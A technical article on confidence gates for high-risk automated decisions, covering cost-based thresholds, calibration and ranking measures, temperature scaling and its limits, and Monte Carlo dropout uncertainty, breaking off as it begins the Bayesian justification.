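# Temperature scaling, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as confidence gates for high-risk automated decisions

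## Confidence gates: thresholds, calibration and ranking

A confidence gate is a rule that decides which cases an automated system may settle alone. For each case, a model produces an answer and a score for how likely that answer is to be right. If the score reaches a set threshold, the answer takes effect. Otherwise the case goes to a person or a safe fallback, a step variously called referral, deferral, abstention or rejection. Confidence gates suit work in which a mistake is much worse than an extra review. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give two examples: a diagnosis network that passes control to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its detection network cannot confidently predict whether something is in the way.

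Three common methods produce the confidence score from the outputs of ordinary neural classifiers. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by one fitted number. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

Such a classifier sorts inputs into K classes. Its last layer yields one raw number per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

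p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The model predicts the class with the largest p_k, and that value, the top-class confidence, is the simplest score a gate can use. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give p_k values of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Raising the first logit to 5 increases the confidence to 0.976. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that this sensitivity comes from the exponential. The formula does not guarantee that a prediction with confidence 0.936 has a 93.6% chance of being right.

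A gate's coverage is the share of cases it lets the model decide alone, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if correct decisions tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The idea is decades older than deep learning, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*.

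### Setting the threshold

Write c_e for the cost of a wrong automated decision and c_r for the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer always gets the case right. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Automation then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_e, and review costs c_r whatever happens. Automating is at least as cheap when

(1 − p)·c_e ≤ c_r, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c_r/c_e.

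If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. But reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share h of cases wrong, and their errors cost as much as the model's, a referral costs c_r + h·c_e and the threshold drops to 1 − c_r/c_e − h. With h = 0.02, the threshold in this example is 0.93.

C. K. Chow derived this kind of rule in 1957 for machines that read characters, and worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (reprinted in Agrawala, 1977). Chow's machine rejects a pattern, and sends it for a rescan or manual inspection, when the most probable class has a probability below 1 − t. Here t is the cost of a reject on a scale from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for an error, which is c_r/c_e above. Chow proved that the error rate cannot exceed t, and that t is also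 the number of errors avoided per additional reject at the margin. At t = 0.05, the 20 referred cases closest to the threshold would have contained about one error, and the other 19 reviews confirm an answer that the model had right. A cost ratio of 20 to 1 justifies those reviews, though they can look wasteful to anyone who counts overturned decisions.

This assumes that p is the true probability, but a real gate uses the model's score. Suppose cases with a score of 0.95 are right only 85% of the time. Automating one has an expected cost of 0.15 × 20 = 3, against 1 for a review, yet the gate automates them all. Over a thousand such cases, the operator expects 50 errors and gets 150, at a cost of 3,000 instead of the 1,000 it would have cost to review them all. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) states more generally that Chow's rule no longer gives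 the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. So fairly large errors far from the threshold may not affect the gate's decisions, but small errors close to it easily can.

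An operator who distrusts the confidence scores can instead set the threshold from labelled cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer this method for another reason: in many applications nobody can say what the costs are, such as the cost of an autopilot disengaging. Their procedure starts from a target error rate, sorts labelled cases by score and runs a binary search over possible thresholds. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted cases and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate. It splits the allowed chance of failure across the steps, so that the final bound holds with a probability chosen in advance. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right on about 93.5% of images. For a target of 1% error, guaranteed with probability 99.9%, the gate kept 78.6% of the held-out images and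 the network got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it kept 96.0%, with an error rate of 4.86%.

Where the costs are known, labelled cases serve just as well. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, choose the threshold τ that minimises

J(τ) = c_e · risk(τ) · coverage(τ) + c_r · (1 − coverage(τ)),

with risk and coverage measured on a validation set. Their gate reads an uncertainty score, so it acts when the score is low. As they raised the cost ratio from 0.5 to 20, the best cut-off moved from 1.0, which accepts every prediction, down to 0.236, which refers a large share of them. The formula charges a fixed price for each referral and, as they note, leaves out whatever may go wrong in the fallback.

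Both procedures set the threshold from observed errors, so the score need not be a probability. They need labelled cases from the population the gate will serve, and they must be repeated whenever the costs change. If the score does behave like a probability, the threshold is 1 − c_r/c_e, which can vary by patient or loan without repeating the procedure or changing the model.

### Calibration and how to measure it

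Calibration is the property that makes a score behave in this way. Among 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated when

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than being the best possible predictor, which gives the true probability for each individual input. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that calibration is still very useful because someone who has only a calibrated score can act on it as though it came from that best predictor. The 20-to-1 gate above lost money because its scores were not calibrated, and a score of 0.95 corresponded to a true probability of 0.85.

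No finite sample can settle whether the equation holds at every p, since hardly any two cases share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n the total, acc(b) the share of correct answers in the bin and conf(b) its mean confidence. Suppose 100 cases fall into two bins. One has 60 cases with mean confidence 0.95, of which 85% are right, and the other has 40 cases with mean confidence 0.70, of which 65% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (here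 0.10), as the measure to monitor in high-risk applications.

The batch has an ECE of only 0.08, but with a threshold of 0.95 and a cost ratio of 20 to 1, using the gate costs more than reviewing every case. The gate automates 60 cases and refers the other 40 for review. Its expected cost is 220, from nine errors at 20 each plus 40 reviews, whereas reviewing all 100 cases would have cost 100. ECE averages over all bins, so it doesn't show how large the calibration gap is in the one region where the gate acts. It also uses the absolute value of each gap, which removes the direction. Direction matters because overconfidence causes costly errors, while underconfidence only causes surplus reviews.

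The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists the bias that bins introduce among the obstacles to an accurate assessment, and describes a variant that adapts the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of cases. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. For example, if half the cases in a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 have confidence 0.91 and are right 96% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and are right 94% of the time, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. The bin therefore adds nothing to the ECE, but a gate with a threshold of 0.95 would automate the less accurate half and refer the other.

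Researchers also report other scores alongside expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true class. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily, with a penalty of 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. Lower is better for both scores. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a large comparison of methods, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note that both are proper scoring rules, meaning that no model can improve its expected score by moving away from the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, the degree to which predictions differ usefully from one case to the next, so a better Brier score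 doesn't prove better calibration, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also warns.

### Ranking quality

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as a gate. If 90% of scans are healthy, a model that outputs "healthy, 0.90" for every scan is right 90% of the time and has an ECE of zero. Ovadia and colleagues use always returning the base rate as their example of perfectly calibrated but uninformative prediction. Because every scan gets the same score, the gate can only automate every decision, with a 10% error rate, or refer every scan.

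Conversely, a poorly calibrated score can still work well as a gate. If a model gives every right answer a score of 0.60 and every wrong answer 0.55, the scores are poor estimates of the probability of being right, since answers scored 0.55 are never right and those scored 0.60 always are. But a threshold of 0.58 accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

The second score has better ranking quality than the first because it places wrong answers below right ones. Ranking quality is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence can rank answers well even when it is poorly calibrated. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave its wrong answers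 an average confidence of 80%, yet its top-class confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the figures were 66% and 0.87.

In the batch of 100 cases, the uncalibrated gate cost 220. Calibration lowers the confidence scores from 0.95 to 0.85 and from 0.70 to 0.65, which puts both groups below the threshold. The gate then refers every case for review, which cuts the cost to 100 but automates nothing. Perfect ranking would cut the cost to 23. Of the 100 answers, 77 were right, so a score that placed all 23 wrong answers at the bottom would let the gate automate the 77 without error and refer only the other 23.

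Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use exactly this ideal as their yardstick. For a model with overall accuracy a, a perfect ordering gives error-free decisions up to coverage a, and an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. They bound the distance between a real gate and this ideal by a sum of five terms:

- noise in the labels that no model could predict
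- a model too weak for the task
- errors in the ranking
- the luck of a finite sample
- a remainder for imperfect training and for data that have shifted since

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does not change the ranking term. At any given coverage, the gate accepts the same cases as before, so it makes the same errors. Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all scores in a range the same value, and the gate then selects among these tied cases more or less at random.

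An operator who sets the threshold from labelled data therefore needs only a condition much weaker than calibration. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, calls it rank-calibration. It requires predictions with lower confidence to have an expected loss at least as high as those with higher confidence, which ensures that a stricter threshold cannot raise the selective risk. When the condition fails, a stricter threshold can increase the risk, as in the bin with scores of 0.91 and 0.99, where moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the error rate among automated cases from 5% to 6%.

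Poor calibration and poor case selection often occur together in practice, although in theory calibration is nearly irrelevant to the choice of cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) evaluated MedFuse, a model that combines several kinds of patient data, on 25 clinical conditions. Where calibration was worse for patients who had the condition, usually a much smaller group than those without it, rejecting low-confidence predictions helped less and sometimes made the results worse. This is a correlation, but there is a plausible mechanism. If a model is overconfident about one group of patients and not about another, the ranking between the groups is wrong as well as the confidence values, and no single order-preserving correction can fix that ranking.

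AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so it can miss poor ranking near the threshold, where ranking matters to a gate. Rabanser and Papernot cite evidence that a method with a better AUROC can have a worse accuracy–coverage curve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats finding an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as three separate operations. Success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

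### Noise, missing knowledge and unfamiliar inputs

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little about similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that further information cannot reduce, and adds that the distinction depends on the setting. For example, two diseases that overlap completely on one blood test may separate cleanly when a second test is added, and the model could then learn to resolve what had looked like noise.

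More data doesn't always reduce lack of knowledge either, though textbooks often define it as reducible. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. Inputs are of type 0 or type 1, and every training case is of type 0, where each label is a coin flip. For type 1, a single hidden coin toss fixes the label for all cases. Even a million more type 0 cases would give no information about that toss, though a single type 1 case would reveal the result. A hospital whose training scans all come from one machine may have the same problem with scans from a second machine.

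Both kinds of uncertainty are grounds for referral. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and answer, which can happen when classes overlap or the model is too simple for its task. Novelty rejection applies to inputs too unlike anything in the training data. Causes of such inputs include broken sensors, deliberate attempts to mislead the model and gradual drift in the population.

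Top-class confidence is a reasonable guide to ambiguity, because a network torn between two classes tends to split its probability between them. There is no similar reason to trust it as a guide to novelty, because the softmax probabilities of the known classes must sum to one however strange the input. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits mostly scored even higher, so confidence still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, although its value was no longer meaningful as a probability.

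Researchers call inputs from a different source than the training data out-of-distribution, or OOD. The term covers two situations that a gate needs to handle differently. Shifted inputs still belong to one of the known classes but look different, such as a rotated digit, a blurred photograph or a scan from another machine. The model may well classify them correctly, but less often. Ovadia and colleagues write that confidence should ideally fall in step with accuracy. A threshold of 0.95 would then keep its meaning, and the gate would refer more cases.

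Novel-class inputs belong to none of the classes on which the model was trained, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier or a disease missing from the training records. Every answer the model can give is wrong, so p is zero and automating the case has an expected loss of the full 20, compared with 1 for a review. The usual calibration measures don't apply, because they compare confidence with accuracy on inputs that have a right answer among the K classes. Tests on novel classes instead measure how well confidence separates known inputs from novel ones, often using AUROC. A good result at separating right answers from wrong ones does not carry over to this task. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and held back five more. Top-class confidence separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but separated posts on familiar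 subjects from posts on unseen ones with an AUROC of only 0.75.

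## How temperature scaling works and what it cannot change

### Why networks become overconfident

Temperature scaling mainly corrects overconfidence, which comes largely from the way classifiers learn. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples. If a two-class network gets a training case right with a gap of 3 between its logits, its confidence is 0.953 and the case contributes 0.049 to the loss. If further training doubles the gap to 6, confidence rises to 0.998 and the contribution falls to 0.002, although the answer was already right. Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to this mechanism, in which a network that already classifies almost every training case correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

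On new cases, the same change can raise the average loss. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 raises the loss on a wrong answer from 3.05 to 6.00, so it lowers the average loss only if the network gets fewer than about 1.5% of cases wrong. Large networks often achieve that on their training data but rarely on other data. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by negative log-likelihood.

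They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but they do not claim that these features cause it. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work in which even simple regression models with few parameters are overconfident, so size can't be the whole explanation. The same group's earlier paper, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), analysed a simplified network whose calibration could be calculated exactly, and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration there too.

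### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling leaves the trained weights alone. It divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A higher T flattens them towards 1/K each for K classes, and a T near zero puts almost all the probability on the top class. Logits of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 0.953 at T = 1 and 0.818 at T = 2.

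To find T, the operator runs the network on labelled cases it was not trained on, stores the logits, and picks the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood. Training used the same loss, but the network makes mistakes at its normal rate on these cases, so overconfidence now raises the loss.

Fitting the temperature T is a one-variable problem, and it is convex when written in terms of β = 1/T. Each case then adds −β·z_y + log Σ_j exp(β·z_j) to the loss, where z_y is the logit of its true class. The first term is linear in β and the second is convex, so the total has a single minimum, as *VOLTA* (2026) proves. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten steps of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second.

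Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best T, the average logit of the true class equals the average of all the logits weighted by their predicted probabilities. Suppose every held-out case has logits of 4 and 1, and the network is right on 80% of them. The true class then has an average logit of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, which the weighted average matches only when the confidence is 0.80. That requires exp(3/T) = 4, or T = 2.16. In real cases, the gaps between logits vary, so one T can match confidence to accuracy only roughly across all of them. If the network makes no errors on the held-out set, there is no best T, because the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. A very accurate model therefore needs a held-out set large enough to include a fair number of its mistakes.

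Clarté and colleagues choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out set, instead of using the usual method of minimizing negative log-likelihood. Across eight combinations of network and image dataset, the usual method gave temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14, and theirs differed by at most 0.14. They also constructed an artificial problem in which the usual method does clearly worse. Both methods produce a single number, so what follows applies to both.

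Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order within a case, so the chosen class and the accuracy stay the same. Some other recalibration methods can change the chosen class, and with it the accuracy. When Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning class by class to a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its error rate rose from 22.6% to 48.3%.

### With two classes, only the threshold moves

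For a two-class model, let d be the gap between the larger and the smaller logit. The confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

At any T, a case with a larger gap gets a higher confidence. Changing T therefore doesn't change the order of the cases or the curve of selective risk against coverage.

Temperature scaling changes which cases a given threshold accepts. A confidence of 0.95 corresponds to d = T·log 19, a gap of 2.94 at T = 1 and of 5.89 at T = 2. Without scaling, a gap of 5.89 gives a confidence of 0.997, so a gate with T = 2 and a threshold of 0.95 accepts exactly the same cases as an unscaled gate with a threshold of 0.997. An operator who sets the threshold from labelled cases gains nothing from scaling, because they would have found the equivalent threshold anyway. Scaling helps an operator who calculates the threshold from costs, as 1 − c_r/c_e, and needs 0.95 to mean roughly 95%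 correct.

### With more classes, the order can change

It is often said that temperature scaling never alters the ranking of cases. With three or more classes that is false. Rabanser and Papernot write the top-class confidence as

s(T) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j/T)),

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one and d_j is the gap between the top logit and that of class j. With two classes the sum has a single term. With more, its growth as T rises depends on how the gaps are distributed, and two cases can overtake one another:

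| Case | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| B | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.527 | 0.427 |

In case A, the top class has one close rival and the third class has almost no probability, so doubling T barely changes the confidence. In case B, the top class has two rivals at a moderate distance, and both gain probability. A gate that could automate only one of these cases would automate B before scaling and A afterwards. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

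*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, notes that a one-to-one transformation of the predicted probabilities does not change a classifier's refinement error, the part of its loss that recalibration cannot remove. Temperature scaling is one-to-one on the full list of probabilities, since anyone who knows T can undo it. But the gate uses only the largest probability in each list, and temperature scaling can change how cases rank by that probability.

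How often temperature scaling swaps the order of two cases is disputed. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps affect a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because the scores of two given cases coincide only at isolated temperatures. This argument seems to overlook that a swap occurs whenever the fitted temperature lies beyond the crossing point. Two cases that cross at T = 1.3, for example, stay in their new order at 1.4 and 1.5 unless they cross again. The frequency of swaps therefore has to be measured. In Rabanser and Papernot's own tests on CIFAR-100, scaling left the distance to a perfect ordering largely unchanged.

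On ImageNet the effect can be much larger. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a study of 523 pretrained classifiers, found that scaling usually improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The models that benefited tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which means they had been underconfident. The ranking tended to get worse in models with a temperature above 1.

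Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 such classifiers and scored each by the area under its risk–coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. They fitted T on 5,000 images and measured the effect on another 45,000. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with an unusually bad ranking, the usual fit improved the score from 0.44 to 0.35, and choosing T to minimise the area lowered it to 0.20. For VGG16, an older and less accurate network, the score was between 0.183 and 0.186 without scaling and with either choice of T.

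They attribute this to some models giving too much probability to very unlikely classes. A low temperature suppresses those classes, so ranking predictions by confidence becomes closer to ranking them by the gap between their top two logits. They suspect that training with softened labels causes the excess probability, but they don't settle the question. The excess probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, since an underconfident model with a thousand classes can give far more probability to unlikely classes than an overconfident model with a hundred.

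An operator should therefore expect scaling an overconfident model to change which cases are selected only slightly, and not necessarily for the better. It is safer to measure the risk–coverage curve again after scaling. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports the curve before and after scaling for this reason. If the operator chooses the temperature to improve the curve rather than calibration, the scores may not behave like probabilities, so the threshold has to be set using labelled cases.

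### What one temperature misses

Temperature scaling computes confidence from the logits alone. If a model gives logits of 4 and 1 to a patient whose disease was missing from the training records, the confidence at T = 2 is 0.818, the same as for a familiar case with those logits. Scaling may move some novel-class inputs below a fixed threshold, but it also moves every familiar case with the same score below it. In a two-class model, the AUROC between familiar and novel inputs stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which scaling doesn't change.

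Groups of familiar cases can also differ in accuracy when their logits are the same. Suppose two hospitals send equal numbers of scans, all with logits of 4 and 1, and the model is right on 90% of scans from the first and 70% from the second. Fitting a single temperature gives T = 2.16 and a confidence of 0.80 for every scan. Overall accuracy is also 80%, so the ECE is zero. But a gate with a threshold of 0.75 would automate every scan, and the model would be wrong on 30% of those from the second hospital. Separate temperatures of 1.37 and 3.54 would give the correct confidences of 0.90 and 0.70, and the gate would then refer all the second hospital's scans.

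An operator who doesn't know which groups matter can look for them indirectly. Rabanser and Papernot describe multicalibration, which requires calibration within many subgroups at once, and build on a proof that it is equivalent to a model being able to predict its own loss. In practice, the operator trains a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the confidence score does, the score is wrong for some recognisable group of cases.

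The fit also assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. If the operator fits T only on data from the first hospital and then connects the second, the gate reports a confidence of 0.90 for scans on which the model is right 70% of the time. The operator could not detect this from the scores without new labels.

Even when the labelled and future cases come from the same distribution, adjusting a single number generally cannot calibrate a model at every level of confidence. Clarté and colleagues cite a proof that one-to-one methods such as temperature scaling cannot guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data. Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial bound on a gate's error rate covers only a single threshold, but it holds for any distribution, as long as the labelled and future cases both come from it.

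### Overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove a stronger negative result. They consider problems with many classes, in which a typical class overlaps with a few others. An input in the region where two equally common classes overlap should get a probability of one half for each. But the network has fitted every training label with high confidence, and its logits hardly change close to a training point. In the overlap, it therefore assigns nearly all the probability to whichever label the nearest training point happens to have.

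Raising T moves probability from that label to all the other classes, when all of it should go to the one other plausible class. The theorem states the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For a fixed amount of overlap, this divergence grows at least in proportion to log K, the same rate as for a uniform guess, even if T is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

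A gate uses only the top-class confidence, which can be correct even when the other probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a model with 100 classes gives ambiguous inputs a top logit of 10 and 99 logits of 0. If the top class is right half the time and one particular rival is right the other half, fitting the temperature gives T = 2.18. The top class then gets the correct probability of 0.50, but the rival gets about 0.005 when it should also have 0.50. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns a score computed over the whole list of probabilities.

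Temperature scaling cannot rank clear cases above ambiguous ones if the model gives both the same logits. If half the inputs are clear and always classified correctly, and the other half are coin tosses, the fitted temperature gives them all a confidence of 0.75. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 then refers every case, and one with a threshold of 0.70 automates every case with a 25% error rate. An ideal gate would automate the clear half without error.

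Chidambaram and Ge's experiments support their theorem less well than they appear to. In one, a network had to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of points in 300 dimensions. After temperature scaling, its negative log-likelihood was 3.7 at one degree of overlap and 4.3 at a higher one. A very large T gives both classes a probability of one half and a negative log-likelihood of only log 2 = 0.69, so the reported temperatures were far from the best available. The most likely reason seems to be that the optimiser stopped too early. The same objection applies to their CIFAR-10 test, in which they changed half the labels in each class to a paired class. They report 5.95, but equal probabilities for ten classes give 2.30. The comparison method, Mixup, trains on blends of two inputs and their labels. It did far better in these tests, but its results on the two clouds, 0.75 and 0.82, were still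 worse than always predicting one half.

### Vector, matrix and input-dependent scaling

More flexible versions of temperature scaling fit more than one number. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty estimation, explains that vector scaling can correct a model that is overconfident about some classes and not others, because it gives each class its own multiplier and offset (2K parameters for K classes). Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full K × K matrix and b is a vector of K offsets. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) counts K(K + 1) parameters, which is 10,100 for 100 classes and about a million for 1,000.

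Vector and matrix scaling can both change the chosen class, and their extra flexibility often doesn't help. Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, while matrix scaling overfitted badly with hundreds of classes and never converged on ImageNet. The 2025 paper adds penalties that keep most of the matrix's entries small to address these problems. Vector scaling may also weaken a gate. Rabanser and Papernot advise against it because of evidence that it consistently lowers AUROC. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) similarly reports that its method improved calibration but not selective classification.

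Input-dependent scaling gives each case its own temperature. In Cattelan and Silva's version, the temperature is proportional to the size of that case's logits after subtracting their mean. Their best-performing variant skips the softmax and uses the largest normalised logit as the score. It improved EfficientNet-V2-XL from 0.44 to 0.17 on their scale and needed fewer than 500 labelled images for near-optimal results on ImageNet. The method relies on the pattern of logits across many classes, so it cannot distinguish between cases in a yes-or-no decision. With two classes, the logits after subtracting the mean are d/2 and −d/2, where d is the difference between the two logits, and dividing them by their own size gives every case the same score.

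## How Monte Carlo dropout works and what its spread means

Temperature scaling assigns the same confidence to any two cases with the same logits. Monte Carlo dropout gets more information from the same network by measuring how much the output varies across repeated runs.

The variation comes from a training technique called dropout. During training, dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate r, and draws a new random pattern of zeros (a mask) for every example. It usually divides the remaining outputs by 1 − r, which keeps the average signal the same. A network trained this way cannot rely too heavily on any one unit, which reduces overfitting. The operator normally turns dropout off after training and runs each new input through the network once.

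Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, made the case for leaving it on. For each input, a classifier then goes through four steps:

1. Run the input through the network S times, with fresh masks each time.
2. Apply the softmax in every pass, which gives S lists of class probabilities.
3. Average the lists and predict the class with the largest average.
4. Measure how much the S lists differ.

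The softmax has to be applied to each pass before averaging. Suppose a two-class network gives a logit gap of 8 in half the passes and −2 in the other half. Averaging the gaps first gives 3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.953. Applying the softmax first gives probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.119, which average to 0.56. More passes make this average more stable but take more computation, and a case close to the threshold can clear the gate on one run and fail on the next.

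### Predictive entropy and mutual information

Write p_k^(s) for the probability of class k in pass s, and p̄_k for its average over the S passes. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the two usual measures of uncertainty. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

H = −Σ_k p̄_k · log p̄_k

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

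I = H − (1/S) · Σ_s H_s, where H_s = −Σ_k p_k^(s) · log p_k^(s)

If all passes give the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Two inputs with the same average show the difference (entropies use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat):

| Input | Probability of class 1 in each pass | Average | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
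|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 in every pass | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 in half, 0.1 in half | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

For input A, every pass rates the classes about equally likely, as it should when the data are noisy. For input B, each pass gives one class a fairly high probability, but the class differs between passes. If the masks represent different plausible explanations of the training data, this disagreement is a sign that the data contain too little information to classify input B.

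A gate should normally use a measure of total uncertainty. If the averages are right, automating the decision on either input gives a wrong answer half the time, and the error is harmful whatever its cause. A gate that used mutual information alone would give input A the best possible score and automate it despite this error rate. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes mutual information in terms of expected loss, as a measure of only the excess risk, which is the loss beyond what the best possible predictor would incur.

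Mutual information is more useful for choosing which cases to label next. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) calls this strategy Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. A label for input A would teach the model little, while a label for input B might settle the disagreement between passes. Mutual information can also serve as a second test for inputs whose average looks safe but whose passes differ.

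Some gates use both the average probability and the variance over passes. In *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2019) use such a gate to detect machine faults. They add the variance to the average probability of a fault and flag the case if the sum exceeds a threshold, which they set to allow a chosen rate of false alarms on normal training data. If class 1 were a fault, input A would score 0.50 and input B 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66, so a threshold of 0.6 would flag only B.

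With two classes, predictive entropy and the averaged top-class confidence rank cases identically, but with more classes they can rank them differently. Average probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 have an entropy of 0.67. If the top class has 0.65 and seven others have 0.05 each, the entropy is 1.33, although the answer is more likely to be right. A gate based on entropy would refer the second case first. If the gate is meant only to catch wrong answers, top-class confidence is the more direct score and, unlike entropy, it fits the threshold 1 − c_r/c_e. Entropy makes more sense if a long list of possible answers is itself a reason for review.

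### The Bayesian claim

Whether disagreement between passes reflects missing knowledge depends on what the masks represent. A Bayesian treatment of a network replaces its single set of weights with a probability distribution over all possible sets. This distribution, the posterior, combines prior assumptions with the training data, and the prediction is an average over it. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

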